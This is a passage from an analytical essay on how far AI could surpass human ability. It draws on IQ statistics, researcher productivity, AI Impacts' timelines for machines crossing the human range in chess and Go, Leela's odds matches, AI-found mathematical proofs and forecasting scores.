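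Nobody appears to have run the test in full, but several groups have trained models on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. That text is too recent for Hassabis's question, so the researchers tried a different test. They showed models of this kind a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. The models succeeded only with one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In the best case, a model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

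Keeping later knowledge out proved difficult. Some modern material got past the filters, so the training data included information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues also used present-day Claude models to train the model in conversation, which they admit affects its behaviour. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to detect such leaks using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The method measures the probability a model assigns to a description of each event, then tests the model with a question about the event. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak.

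Even a clean model's results would be hard to interpret. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If such a model failed to discover general relativity, it might be too weak, and researchers would learn little about GPT-6.2 Astra from the failure. They would also have to decide what to ask the model. If they asked for a theory of gravity that fits with special relativity, they would already be supplying the question that Wolf thinks only a genius would ask.

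Wolf had suggested an easier version, testing a current model on a discovery too recent for it to know. Researchers could then use the strongest models available, but they would have to wait for a suitable discovery.

### Wolf's argument after 2026

Wolf expected in 2025 that AI would soon produce at least one proof more elegant than any by the best mathematicians, and said in advance that it wouldn't count. He also discounted "move 37", the move by DeepMind's program AlphaGo that astonished Go experts in 2016. In his view, it was a brilliant answer to a question set by the rules of Go, while an Einstein would have invented the game. AI's proofs of famous conjectures in 2026 therefore don't refute him, because people had posed the problems. An essay by Giorgos Evangelopoulos, quoted by NewsNowGr, compares these systems to someone who finds a needle after somebody else has built the haystack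 and pointed to where to look.

Recent work in physics partly supports Wolf. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, and that in some cases where it disagreed with the experts, the experts were wrong. But the physicist Suvrat Raju says models still lack scientific taste, by which he means the ability to choose a question worth studying.

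A chemistry experiment is harder for Wolf to dismiss. Inc. Russia reports that Google DeepMind and the Polish startup Molecule.one let their AI system choose a promising line of research instead of giving it a problem to solve. It chose to join carbon atoms by removing a nitrogen atom from between them, in a single vessel instead of several steps, and took half an hour to plan 384 experiments for a robotic laboratory. Most of the first reactions went badly. Chemists noticed that some of the ingredients were incompatible and helped correct the conditions. After 31 days the team had made 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues.

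This is a new question, but working chemists ask questions like it every month, and people helped to answer it, so it is nothing like relativity. But current AI can do more than invent useless variations on known theories, which was all Wolf said he could do as a student. His statement that language models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts is no longer true after results like the identification of de Chabot.

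Wolf's narrower claim, that AI hasn't produced a paradigm shift, still stands. The most ambitious candidate so far is a new approach to quantum gravity that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran developed with a great deal of help from GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports reactions ranging from praise to Peter Woit calling it a "publicity stunt". By Wolf's own count, all the world's scientists together produce only one or two paradigm shifts a year, and recognition often comes much later. That AI hasn't produced one yet is therefore only weak evidence that it can't. Wolf blamed the way developers train models, which they can change.

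### Uneven and still far ahead

An uneven profile doesn't limit how capable an AI could become. Suppose the best human experts score 1 on each of three abilities, and an AI scores 100, 30 and 0.5, so it is worse than the experts at the third. If a later version triples every score, to 300, 90 and 1.5, it beats the experts at all three, even though its profile is as uneven as before.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept part of this. Following the philosopher Susan Schneider, they warn that AI needn't pass through a humanlike stage before superintelligence, so anyone who waits for a machine that resembles a person may be caught off guard. But they expect people to keep some advantages as long as brains and AI have different designs. The difference in design alone doesn't show that people will keep them. As Kelly notes, engineers achieved flight with propellers and fixed wings, a method unknown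 in nature. Planes now fly faster and further than any bird. They still can't perch on a twig, but air travel doesn't require that.

How much a weakness matters depends on the task and on whether anyone else can make up for it. An AI that is bad at handling objects can pay people to handle them, as MIRI pointed out about the cat. A habit of guessing is more serious, because a system that doesn't detect gaps in its knowledge can't tell when it needs help. A lack of original questions would slow science but matter much less in a war, where a general can supply the question.

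## How far apart ordinary people and geniuses are

Einstein is a useful yardstick for superintelligence only if people know roughly how far he stood above everyone else. Yudkowsky's 2008 diagrams put him right next to the village idiot, while Hofstadter wanted him much farther to the right. IQ scores can't settle the disagreement because they can't measure that distance.

### What an IQ score means

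To calculate an IQ score, a tester counts how many questions someone gets right, finds the share of people of the same age who do worse, and converts that share into a position on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who does better than 84% of people their age scores 115, and someone who does better than 97.7% scores 130. Because the score is based on rank, it doesn't show how far apart two people are in ability, just as the finishing order of a race doesn't show how far ahead the winner was.

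"Twice as intelligent" has no defined meaning, because the ratio between two people's IQ scores depends on the test's standard deviation. If it is 15, people two standard deviations above and below average score 130 and 70, a ratio of 1.9. Some tests use 24, and on those the same two people would score 148 and 52, a ratio of 2.8, though neither person's intelligence has changed.

IQ also ranks people against each other, and the cleverest of eight billion people would score about 195. An IQ of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above average, which on a bell curve means one person in a number with more than 94,000 digits. Giving a future AI an IQ of 10,000 can only mean that it would be very clever. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, mentions a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering could in principle produce people a hundred standard deviations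 above average. Alexander translates this as an IQ of about 1,000, though at 15 points per standard deviation it would be 1,600. Both figures depend on the assumption that the effects of genes on ordinary people's scores keep adding up far beyond the range of anyone who has ever lived.

Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* gives two invented intelligence scales, with a warning in capital letters that IQ doesn't actually work this way. On the first, the village idiot scores 60, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If computers gained two points a year, they would take 70 years to get from the idiot to Einstein. The second scale reflects how long evolution took and how much brains changed along the way. It puts rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, the idiot at 90 and Einstein at 100, so at the same rate computers would cross the gap between the same two human brains in five years.

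He then writes that superintelligences will be as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond a village idiot. On his second scale, that gap is only ten points, a third of the gap between a rat and a chimpanzee, so it hardly supports his comparison with people's power over lions. An AI might keep improving past that point, but the Einstein analogy implies a large advantage only if the human range is wide.

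### Ten times the papers

Unlike intelligence, some kinds of achievement can be counted. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, who reported in 1957 that a laboratory's top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as its least productive ones, who were the largest group.

The statistician Alfred Lotka had found a similar pattern in 1926 among authors of chemistry and physics papers. By the rule now known as Lotka's law, the number of authors who write n papers is about

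$$\frac{1}{n^2}$$

of the number who write just one. If nobody writes more than 100, then 61% of authors write a single paper, and the 6% who write ten or more produce 45% of all papers.

These comparisons leave out most of humanity, since they cover only people good enough to work in the field. The Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students, also leaves out most people. AI Impacts mentions a year in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. This is another reason to be careful with ratios, since the ratio between those scores is infinite even though the entrants who scored zero could all do a great deal of mathematics that most people can't.

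Shockley's explanation doesn't require anyone to be ten times as clever as a colleague. Publishing a paper takes several abilities, such as finding a good problem, making progress on it, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop. He suggested that output depends on the product of about eight such factors. Someone 50% better at each would then produce

$$1.5^8 \approx 26$$

times as much, and a tenfold difference needs an advantage of only a third in each. The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, which Jones applies to whole countries, uses similar arithmetic, but there the factors belong to different workers.

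Competition can turn small differences in ability into even larger differences in results. The fastest sprinter in the world may be only 1% faster than the next, yet win nearly every race. Credit for a discovery also goes mostly to whoever makes it first. If two physicists work on the same ten problems and one always finishes 5% sooner, the faster one gets credit for all ten discoveries.

The two explanations have different consequences for AI. If Shockley was right, a machine moderately better than the best scientists at every part of research would get many times as much done. In the race, the faster physicist only takes the credit for work that the slower one would soon have finished, so science as a whole speeds up by 5%. We can't tell from paper counts how much each explanation contributes, or separate ability from training or from the money and students that famous researchers attract.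 But unequal output is compatible with a narrow range of ability.

Shockley's formula multiplies eight factors, so an AI that couldn't choose a problem at all would publish nothing by itself, however good it was at the other seven. A person could choose problems for it, but would have to do so as fast as the AI worked through them.

### Similar brains, broken in different places

Yudkowsky put the idiot close to Einstein on the scale of intelligence mainly because their brains share a design. AI Impacts replies that people would differ noticeably in ability whether or not it was easy to build a better brain, because new harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually. Breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design, or that adding a random part would improve it. Similarly, a brain-dead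 person's brain can have much the same structure as a healthy person's, but that doesn't mean an AI as capable as the brain-dead person is nearly as capable as the healthy one.

This is a good answer to the argument from shared design, but as Alexander pointed out, it doesn't show how wide the human range is compared with the gap between people and other animals. He used the encephalisation quotient, which compares the size of an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. Mice have a quotient of 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (five units against two).

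Alexander also noted that brain volumes in a sample of 46 men ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread nearly as large as the gap between the smallest of them and a chimpanzee. He took seriously the possibility that humans are so far beyond other animals that people can differ hugely from one another even if their differences are a small part of that distance. Similarly, the difference in size between two kinds of blue whale is larger than that between an elephant and a bacterium. But brain size is only weakly related to intelligence among people, so the volumes are poor evidence of how far Einstein was from an ordinary person.

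### How long machines took to overtake people

If the range of human ability is narrow, an AI that reaches the bottom of it should soon pass the top. AI Impacts has tested this by finding the year a program first performed like a human beginner and the year one first matched or beat the best people.

The longest record is for chess, where players have Elo ratings. These measure playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their score against each other. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures from 1957, when a program apparently had a rating of about 800, typical of a beginner. It ends the period in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902 and Garry Kasparov had 2851. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion, in 1997, but the paper doesn't use that date because winning one match doesn't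 prove a higher rating.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that Go programs were better than beginners by 1987 and that AlphaGo overtook the best players in 2017. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives the estimate for draughts, and Korzekwa (2020) gives the one for the video game StarCraft in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covers a test in which a program has five guesses at what a photograph shows.

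| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | late 2018 | about 21 |
| Recognising photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Some of these dates are rough. The draughts program Chinook never beat the champion, Marion Tinsley. They drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because he had cancer. In StarCraft, the final opponent was a strong professional who had finished about thirteenth in that year's championship standings.

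Even so, the table is strong evidence that machines don't always go quickly from beginner to champion. Alexander had once cited Go as evidence that they do, because programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating a world champion within six months. He found Grace's longer record very convincing, since those six months came after decades of improvement.

The photographs are an exception partly because nobody trains to be a champion at recognising them. The beginner's score is the median of five people who tried the task, 81% correct. The trained score comes from one person who had learned many of the categories and got 94.9% correct. If people competed seriously at recognising photographs, the best of them might do much better.

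A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay had suggested another reason why tasks might differ. The village idiot and Einstein both learned a language as children, recognise objects and understand what other people want. They differ far more in slow, deliberate reasoning. Alexander compared playing chess with a human brain to building a calculator out of blocks in Minecraft, which is painfully slow even though the computer running the game is very powerful. On this theory, the human range is wide in chess because beginners use hardly any of their brains' power on it, and narrow in vision because everyone sees well. Alexander admitted that driving doesn't fit the theory. It relies on seeing and moving, but in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers.

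Another problem with the method, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, is that researchers test some programs only against experts, so nobody knows when those programs passed beginners. This happened with automated diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that the technology started just below expert level and still took around ten years to reach it.

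The number of years AI takes to get from beginner to champion also depends on how hard people try and how quickly computers improve. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* estimates that chess programs gain 30 to 60 Elo points each time computing power doubles. At that rate, the 2,100 points from beginner to champion would take 35 to 70 doublings. If computing power doubled every eighteen months to two years, there were only about 25 to 33 doublings in the 49 years chess programs took, so better software must account for some of the gain.

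People may gain much more from extra brain size. Brain size varies by about 10% between people and correlates with intelligence at about a third, which suggests that doubling a brain would raise intelligence by roughly two standard deviations. AI Impacts guesses that each doubling would add 300 Elo points, so seven doublings would cover the whole human range. This guess is very rough, and a correlation among people may not show what doubling a brain would do. But it illustrates how the range could be wide for old chess programs and fairly narrow for a machine that worked more like a brain.

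### Language models cross faster

Language models have climbed through parts of the human range in a few years. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, guessing gives 25%. Crowd workers recruited online scored 34.5%, and the estimated score for experts was 89.8%. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, somewhat above the crowd workers. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and o1 passed the expert estimate with 91.8% in late 2024.

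General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* extends this to many technical and scientific benchmarks by placing groups of people on the same scale as the models:

| Group | Score on the scale | When the best models caught up |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Educated people from other fields | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Experts in the field | 2.54 | May 2025 |
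| Top performers | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

By these figures, top performers are as far above experts as experts are above average people. But the top performers' score depends on very little data. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90% on a set of hard competition problems, and a top player got 90% on a geography test. The forecast also looks late for competition mathematics, since two AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

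The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab also had to leave out 8 of 38 benchmarks, mostly puzzles and common-sense questions that people find easy but models used to do badly on. With these included, average people ranked above experts, because average people had mostly taken the easy tests and experts the hard ones. In 2026 the lab replaced the single scale with separate measures of four skills. By that summer, the best models were above every group of people in scientific knowledge and about level with educated non-specialists on long computer tasks. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed average people but not experts.

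### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2025

In 2025, an X user wrote that the chart with a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had proved "completely wrong". Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated this distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". But he said that this was one of the few subjects on which his peers had offered a clear bet against him, and that he had won. He added that the distance was less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

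Yudkowsky was apparently referring to a public disagreement with the AI researcher Paul Christiano over whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano had put the chance at about 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Systems from two companies reached that level in July 2025. Yudkowsky deserves some credit, but he gave the event only about twice the probability Christiano did, so the result favours his view by only about two to one.

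Readers on a discussion forum then disagreed about what he had conceded. One thought the diagram was the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being badly wrong about AI. Another had always taken the 2008 essay to be about the room above Einstein, and couldn't see how recent models counted against that. The first reader apologised for being sloppy, but Yudkowsky replied that the apology was unnecessary. He said he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein, and he hadn't thought either reader was talking about the vastness of the space above Einstein.

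How wrong Yudkowsky was depends on what he had predicted. In his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a sudden jump in ability to take weeks or hours, though he was talking about an AI far more advanced than today's. A reader who had once worked at MIRI remembered the claim as being that AI would take days, weeks or months to go from doing almost no intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity. Others thought that even ten years from idiot to Einstein would be nearly instant compared with the history of AI. Five years is far longer than weeks or hours, but about a tenth of the time chess took.

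Yudkowsky's dates don't fit together very well. If AI reached the idiot's level in 2024, that was only about a year before he wrote, so his five-year period must either start with an earlier model or include a forecast. The endpoint is also unclear, because AI is already very strong in mathematics but may still have a long way to go in choosing original scientific questions, which Wolf regards as Einstein's real gift.

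### Why the crossing took years

Some readers defended the diagram by arguing that models substitute knowledge for intelligence. A model has read far more than any person, including many worked solutions, so it can compete with clever people without being very clever itself. More knowledge improves its results only slowly, which would explain why models improve gradually even if the brains of an idiot and a genius are almost the same.

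If this explanation is right, models should do relatively badly when they have to learn something new from a few examples. *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight students played 20 rounds of Twenty Questions, a game of identifying something by asking yes-or-no questions. All eight finished with a higher total score than Claude, the best of the models. This result fits the prediction, but it comes from a small study of one game, and Claude has improved a great deal since.

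Another reason machines might learn slowly is that developers have had little incentive to make game-playing programs learn from a thousand games when a computer can play millions against itself almost for free. Game-playing networks are also far smaller than a brain, and larger networks tend to learn more from the same data. Besides, much of what people call intelligence may itself be knowledge of how to solve problems, in which case models aren't substituting knowledge for intelligence.

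Yudkowsky seems to favour the explanation that AI slowed down near human level because it learned by imitating people. Developers first train language models to predict human writing, and the internet contains an enormous amount of writing by ordinary people but very little by geniuses. Training therefore takes a model from nothing to something like an ordinary person very quickly, but each further improvement requires new research. On this view, a machine that learned in another way might not slow down near human level.

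Critics replied that they saw no slowdown. They thought performance had risen steadily each time computing power was multiplied, and at least as fast after GPT-4 as before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites measurements by the research group METR of the length of tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take a person. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons* puts more recent growth at ten times a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

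The acceleration could support the imitation theory. Developers had begun to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever works, so it depends less on human examples. But they were also spending more on computing, both to train models and to run them for longer on each problem. Either change might explain the faster growth.

Imitation of human writing can't explain the table of games, because early chess programs worked mostly by searching through possible moves and still took 49 years to cross the human range. That leaves the simplest explanation, that the human range was always wide. It fits the games, the unequal output of scientists and the gradual rise of language models. It explains less well why language models crossed the range in only a few years, though investment and computing power grew much faster in that period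 than in the chess era.

Go can help separate these last two explanations. In October 2017, DeepMind described a version of AlphaGo that started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it was better than the version that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol the year before. It had passed through the entire human range in less than three days, while researchers had needed more than thirty years to get programs through that range. The years in AI Impacts' table therefore seem mostly to measure how long people took to find a good method, rather than how long a machine took to improve once they had one.

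A fair comparison would therefore measure the gap between ordinary people and geniuses in computing power instead of years. Researchers could train some systems on human examples and others purely by trial and error, then record how many times more computing power each needs to go from an ordinary person's level to the best human's on several tasks. If both kinds need a very large increase, the range of human ability is wide. If only the systems trained on human examples do, Yudkowsky's explanation is better, and a change of training method could take AI from ordinary to genius level much faster than its history suggests.

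Testing the knowledge explanation would take a different experiment, because either kind of system could be relying on what it had already learned. Researchers would have to invent games or branches of mathematics that appear in no training data, and count how many examples people and models need to become good at them. If the strongest models need no more examples than a clever person does, their knowledge isn't making up for a lack of intelligence. If they need many times more, current AI has reached genius level in some subjects without learning as a genius does, and a machine that combined AI's knowledge with a human's ability to learn quickly could be far ahead of both.

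## How much better than the best humans a mind could be

A task's headroom is how much better than the best humans a mind could be at it. Noughts and crosses has none, because even a child can learn to play it perfectly. Machines are already far better than the best people at some other tasks. If most important tasks were like noughts and crosses, a superintelligence would be little more than a faster and more numerous version of the best people, and Amodei's geniuses would represent it well.

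### Chess above the best human player

If one player's Elo rating is d points higher than another's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

A gap of 800 Elo points gives the stronger player an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99 per game. The weaker player can expect about one point from a hundred games, perhaps by drawing two of them. Another 400 Elo points would reduce that to about one point from a thousand games.

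Magnus Carlsen leads the human rating list for December 2026 with 2804 points, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). In May, the program Stockfish 17.1 had a rating of 3792 on the computer chess list CCRL (2026). With a gap of 988 points, Carlsen would score about three points in a thousand games against it.

The subtraction isn't strictly valid, because the two ratings come from different pools. Carlsen's comes from slow games against people, and Stockfish's comes from fast games against other programs. Only differences within a pool are meaningful, so CCRL could add 500 points to every program's rating without changing any prediction. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another. Both lists are for versions of chess with shuffled starting positions,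 but they use different pools of games.

Still, the gap between the best chess programs and the best humans is clearly huge. In *Just how good are modern chess computers*, nem writes that by 2016 almost a decade had passed since any human had won a game against a top program. The best program at that time, Stockfish 8, was rated about 3378. If that rating is comparable with CCRL's, Stockfish 17.1 would score about 92% against Stockfish 8, so a program that no human could beat was still far below what was possible.

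Chess has a ceiling, since every position is a win, a draw or a loss if both sides play perfectly. But a perfect player wouldn't necessarily have a high rating. A reader of Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* imagined two programs that never turn a won position into a draw or a drawn one into a loss. One sets traps and beats every human, while the other offers a draw whenever the position is theoretically drawn and might never reach a rating of 1000. So part of being better than people at chess is being good at exploiting their mistakes.

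### Winning without a queen

Odds matches, in which the stronger side starts with pieces missing, show how much material its extra skill is worth. Volunteers have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, to play at this disadvantage.

In November 2025, a version without one of its rooks played 31 slow games against players at a chess club in Jerusalem, the best of whom was an international master rated 2463. There was prize money for wins and draws. Leela played at blitz speed, with up to twelve games at once on a home computer. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, which is 22 points out of 31. The Elo formula also works backwards, from a score to a difference in rating:

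$$d = 400 \log_{10}\frac{22}{9} \approx 155.$$

The opponents' average rating was 2166, so Leela performed like a player rated 2321, despite the missing rook.

Hikaru Nakamura, whose rating of 2792 makes him joint second in the world, has played several matches against these programs. When Leela started without a knight, he scored 12.5% in blitz, much better than the 4% that other players in the world's top 50 had managed in 80 games (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). Nakamura expected a missing rook to make more of a difference than it did. He lost the match without the rook too, although he moved first in eight of the fourteen games (Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

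Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a harder test, in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Three grandmasters, nine international masters and others played more than 400 games at the slower of the speeds he allowed. Only grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, and he had a losing record on his first day.

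| What Leela gave up | Opponent | Speed | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | blitz | 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Jerusalem club players | slow | 22–9 |
| Queen for a knight | Felix Xie, international master | blitz | 32–25 |
| Queen for a knight | Xiong | blitz | 14–20 |

Leela often played for blocked positions, where its opponents couldn't easily use their extra material. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average, and players with only seconds left made mistakes. They do much better with more time. Leela's performance rating without a rook was 2909 in blitz against players from the world's top 50, about 600 points higher than in the slow games in Jerusalem.

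The value of a piece also depends on the speed of the game. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) valued a knight at three points of material and each point at roughly 70 Elo, so playing without a second knight should lower Leela's rating by about 210 Elo. In slow games the drop seems to be far larger, since a fair opponent would be rated about 2600 when Leela starts without one knight and perhaps 2000 when it starts without both.

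So even a program about a thousand points better than any human can't give a strong grandmaster odds of much more than a knight in a slow game. Skill can make up for only some missing resources, and for fewer when the opponent has time to think. Still, it can make up for more than experts expected. For decades, most people thought it obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer.

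### Theorems nobody could prove

Chess may be a misleading example. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* argues that programmers can always improve a chess program with better algorithms and more computing power, because the game has simple rules and no hidden information. Translating a document, inventing a technology or running an organisation depends at least as much on knowledge.

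Mathematics, like chess, has exact rules, and a computer can check whether a proof follows them. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the number of primes below x differs from a certain smooth curve by not much more than the square root of x. Mathematicians failed to prove it for 167 years. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

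Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. This suggests that Claude was further ahead of him in carrying out the proof than in choosing a direction, though the comparison covers only one mathematician and one problem. The proof shows that there was room to improve on what human mathematicians had achieved alone, but not how much, since people might have found a proof ten years later or never.

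Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, gives another example. An AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, and Terence Tao, whom Smith calls the greatest living mathematician, used AI to help him understand the solution.

Manheim, in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, suspects that whether people can follow what a much better mind does depends on the field. He thinks they can in chess, where even a superhuman program's strangest moves mostly make sense afterwards. The first version of the Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines, which would take about 197 days to read at one line per second without sleeping. Five days later there was a version with 76,000 lines, which would take 21 hours. The first proof was about 220 times longer than necessary, so whatever wrote it also had plenty of room to improve.

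Some problems in mathematics have an exact ceiling. The usual way of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. Decades of human work had reduced this to about n^2.37. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's AI found a method that takes about n^2.25 and proved that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier described in November. For tables a million numbers wide, ignoring constant factors, the best possible method is faster than the best human one by a factor of

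$$\left(10^{6}\right)^{2.37-2.25} = 10^{0.72} \approx 5.$$

People had already made the task about six thousand times faster than the usual method, which was most of the improvement possible. Many researchers had expected the exponent to fall to 2, and nobody could have known before the proof that there was less room for improvement than they hoped.

Mathematics as a whole has no such ceiling. If a general rule could give the maximum length of a theorem's shortest proof from the length of its statement, a computer could decide whether any statement has a proof by checking every possible proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can decide this for every statement. So for any such rule, some short statements have only proofs that are longer than the rule allows, and a better mathematician will never run out of harder theorems. Many of those theorems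 may be useless or uninteresting, though.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Research in most sciences is less like chess, because nobody can check an idea just by thinking about it. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn measured how well AI models choose experiments. The models designed experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research and drew conclusions from the results. The same coding program ran all the experiments, so a model couldn't do well just by programming better.

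Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as those attempts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, models would have matched the best experts less than four months before they reached Opus 5.5's result.

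This matters for Amodei's argument about marginal returns to intelligence. If a project is half thinking and half waiting for experiments, thinking a hundred times as fast only doubles its pace. If the fast mind also needed 2.3 times fewer experiments, the project would go about four and a half times as fast.

That calculation takes a result from AI research and applies it to other fields, where it may not hold. Experiments on AI models are cheap, quick and easy to repeat, and the models were trained on a lot of text about such experiments. A mouse study won't give a clear result in an hour, so a biologist can't save time by ending it then. The trend must also end at some point, because some experiments are unavoidable. But the result shows that the best human experts were not close to the limit, at least in AI research.

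### A rounder ball

François Chollet argued in March 2026 that it is a mistake to treat intelligence like height, as something that can always increase. In posts that Noahpinion quotes, he calls it a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". On this view, raising intelligence is like making a ball rounder, and once the ball is nearly round, further work hardly changes it. He thinks individual people aren't quite at the limit. Machines will also have faster processing and perfect memory, but in his view people can mostly get these from tools such as notebooks and computers.

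A ratio of this kind would have a maximum, as the efficiency of an engine does, but that doesn't show how close people are to it. If people convert experience into skill at 90% of the best possible rate, a perfect mind could learn only 11% more from the same experience. If they convert it at 1% of that rate, a perfect mind could learn a hundred times as much. The posts don't give a figure. People learn from far less data than today's AI models need, which shows only that people are closer to the limit than the models are.

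Small improvements near a limit can also decide who wins. In Jerusalem, every player who beat Leela had an accuracy of at least 97% according to a computer check, while some players lost with 90 to 92%. By Chollet's comparison with the roundness of a ball, both groups were already fairly close to the limit.

A year before Chollet, Smith similarly suggested that people might already be near the maximum at a few things, such as finding patterns in scarce data and putting good judgement into words. Talking to Tao about mathematics, he wrote, is like talking to a superhuman, but on where to have lunch, Tao would sound like any fairly smart person. That may be because the best lunch recommendation can't be much better than a good one. This limit comes from the task rather than from intelligence, and it wouldn't apply to designing a drug.

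### Elections and irreducible error

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human limitations matter more in chess than in most practical tasks. Many other tasks have a high irreducible error, which is prediction error that no reasoner can remove because the outcome is partly random or the data don't determine it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

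A common way of scoring a forecast is to square the difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event really has probability p and the forecaster says q, the average score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

A forecaster's average Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of an irreducible error and the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. Only the gap depends on skill. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning and an expert says 60%. The expert's average score would be 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22, while a perfect forecaster's would be 0.21. A superintelligence could therefore lower the expert's score by less than 5% here.

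This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but it doesn't show how much the improvement might be worth. Someone who knows that the candidate's real chance is 70% can buy a 60-cent bet that pays a dollar if the candidate wins, for an average profit of about 17%. Over thousands of bets, an advantage that hardly changes the score could make a trader very rich.

The irreducible error also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose better polling shows that half of these 70% candidates have a 95% chance and the other half have a 45% chance. The average is still 70%, but the lowest possible score falls from 0.21 to about 0.15. A mind that reasoned no better but was better at finding information could therefore beat what had looked like a perfect forecast.

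In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, scored 0.081 on its forecasting test and the best AI model scored 0.101, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. Lower scores are better. If the models kept improving at the same rate, they would catch up around November 2026. Catching up wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, since they doubt only that AI will pull meaningfully ahead. If they are right, the models' scores should flatten out near those of the superforecasters. A direct test would have to separate the questions about geopolitics from the many about things like economic data.

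### Predicting a pinball and playing pinball

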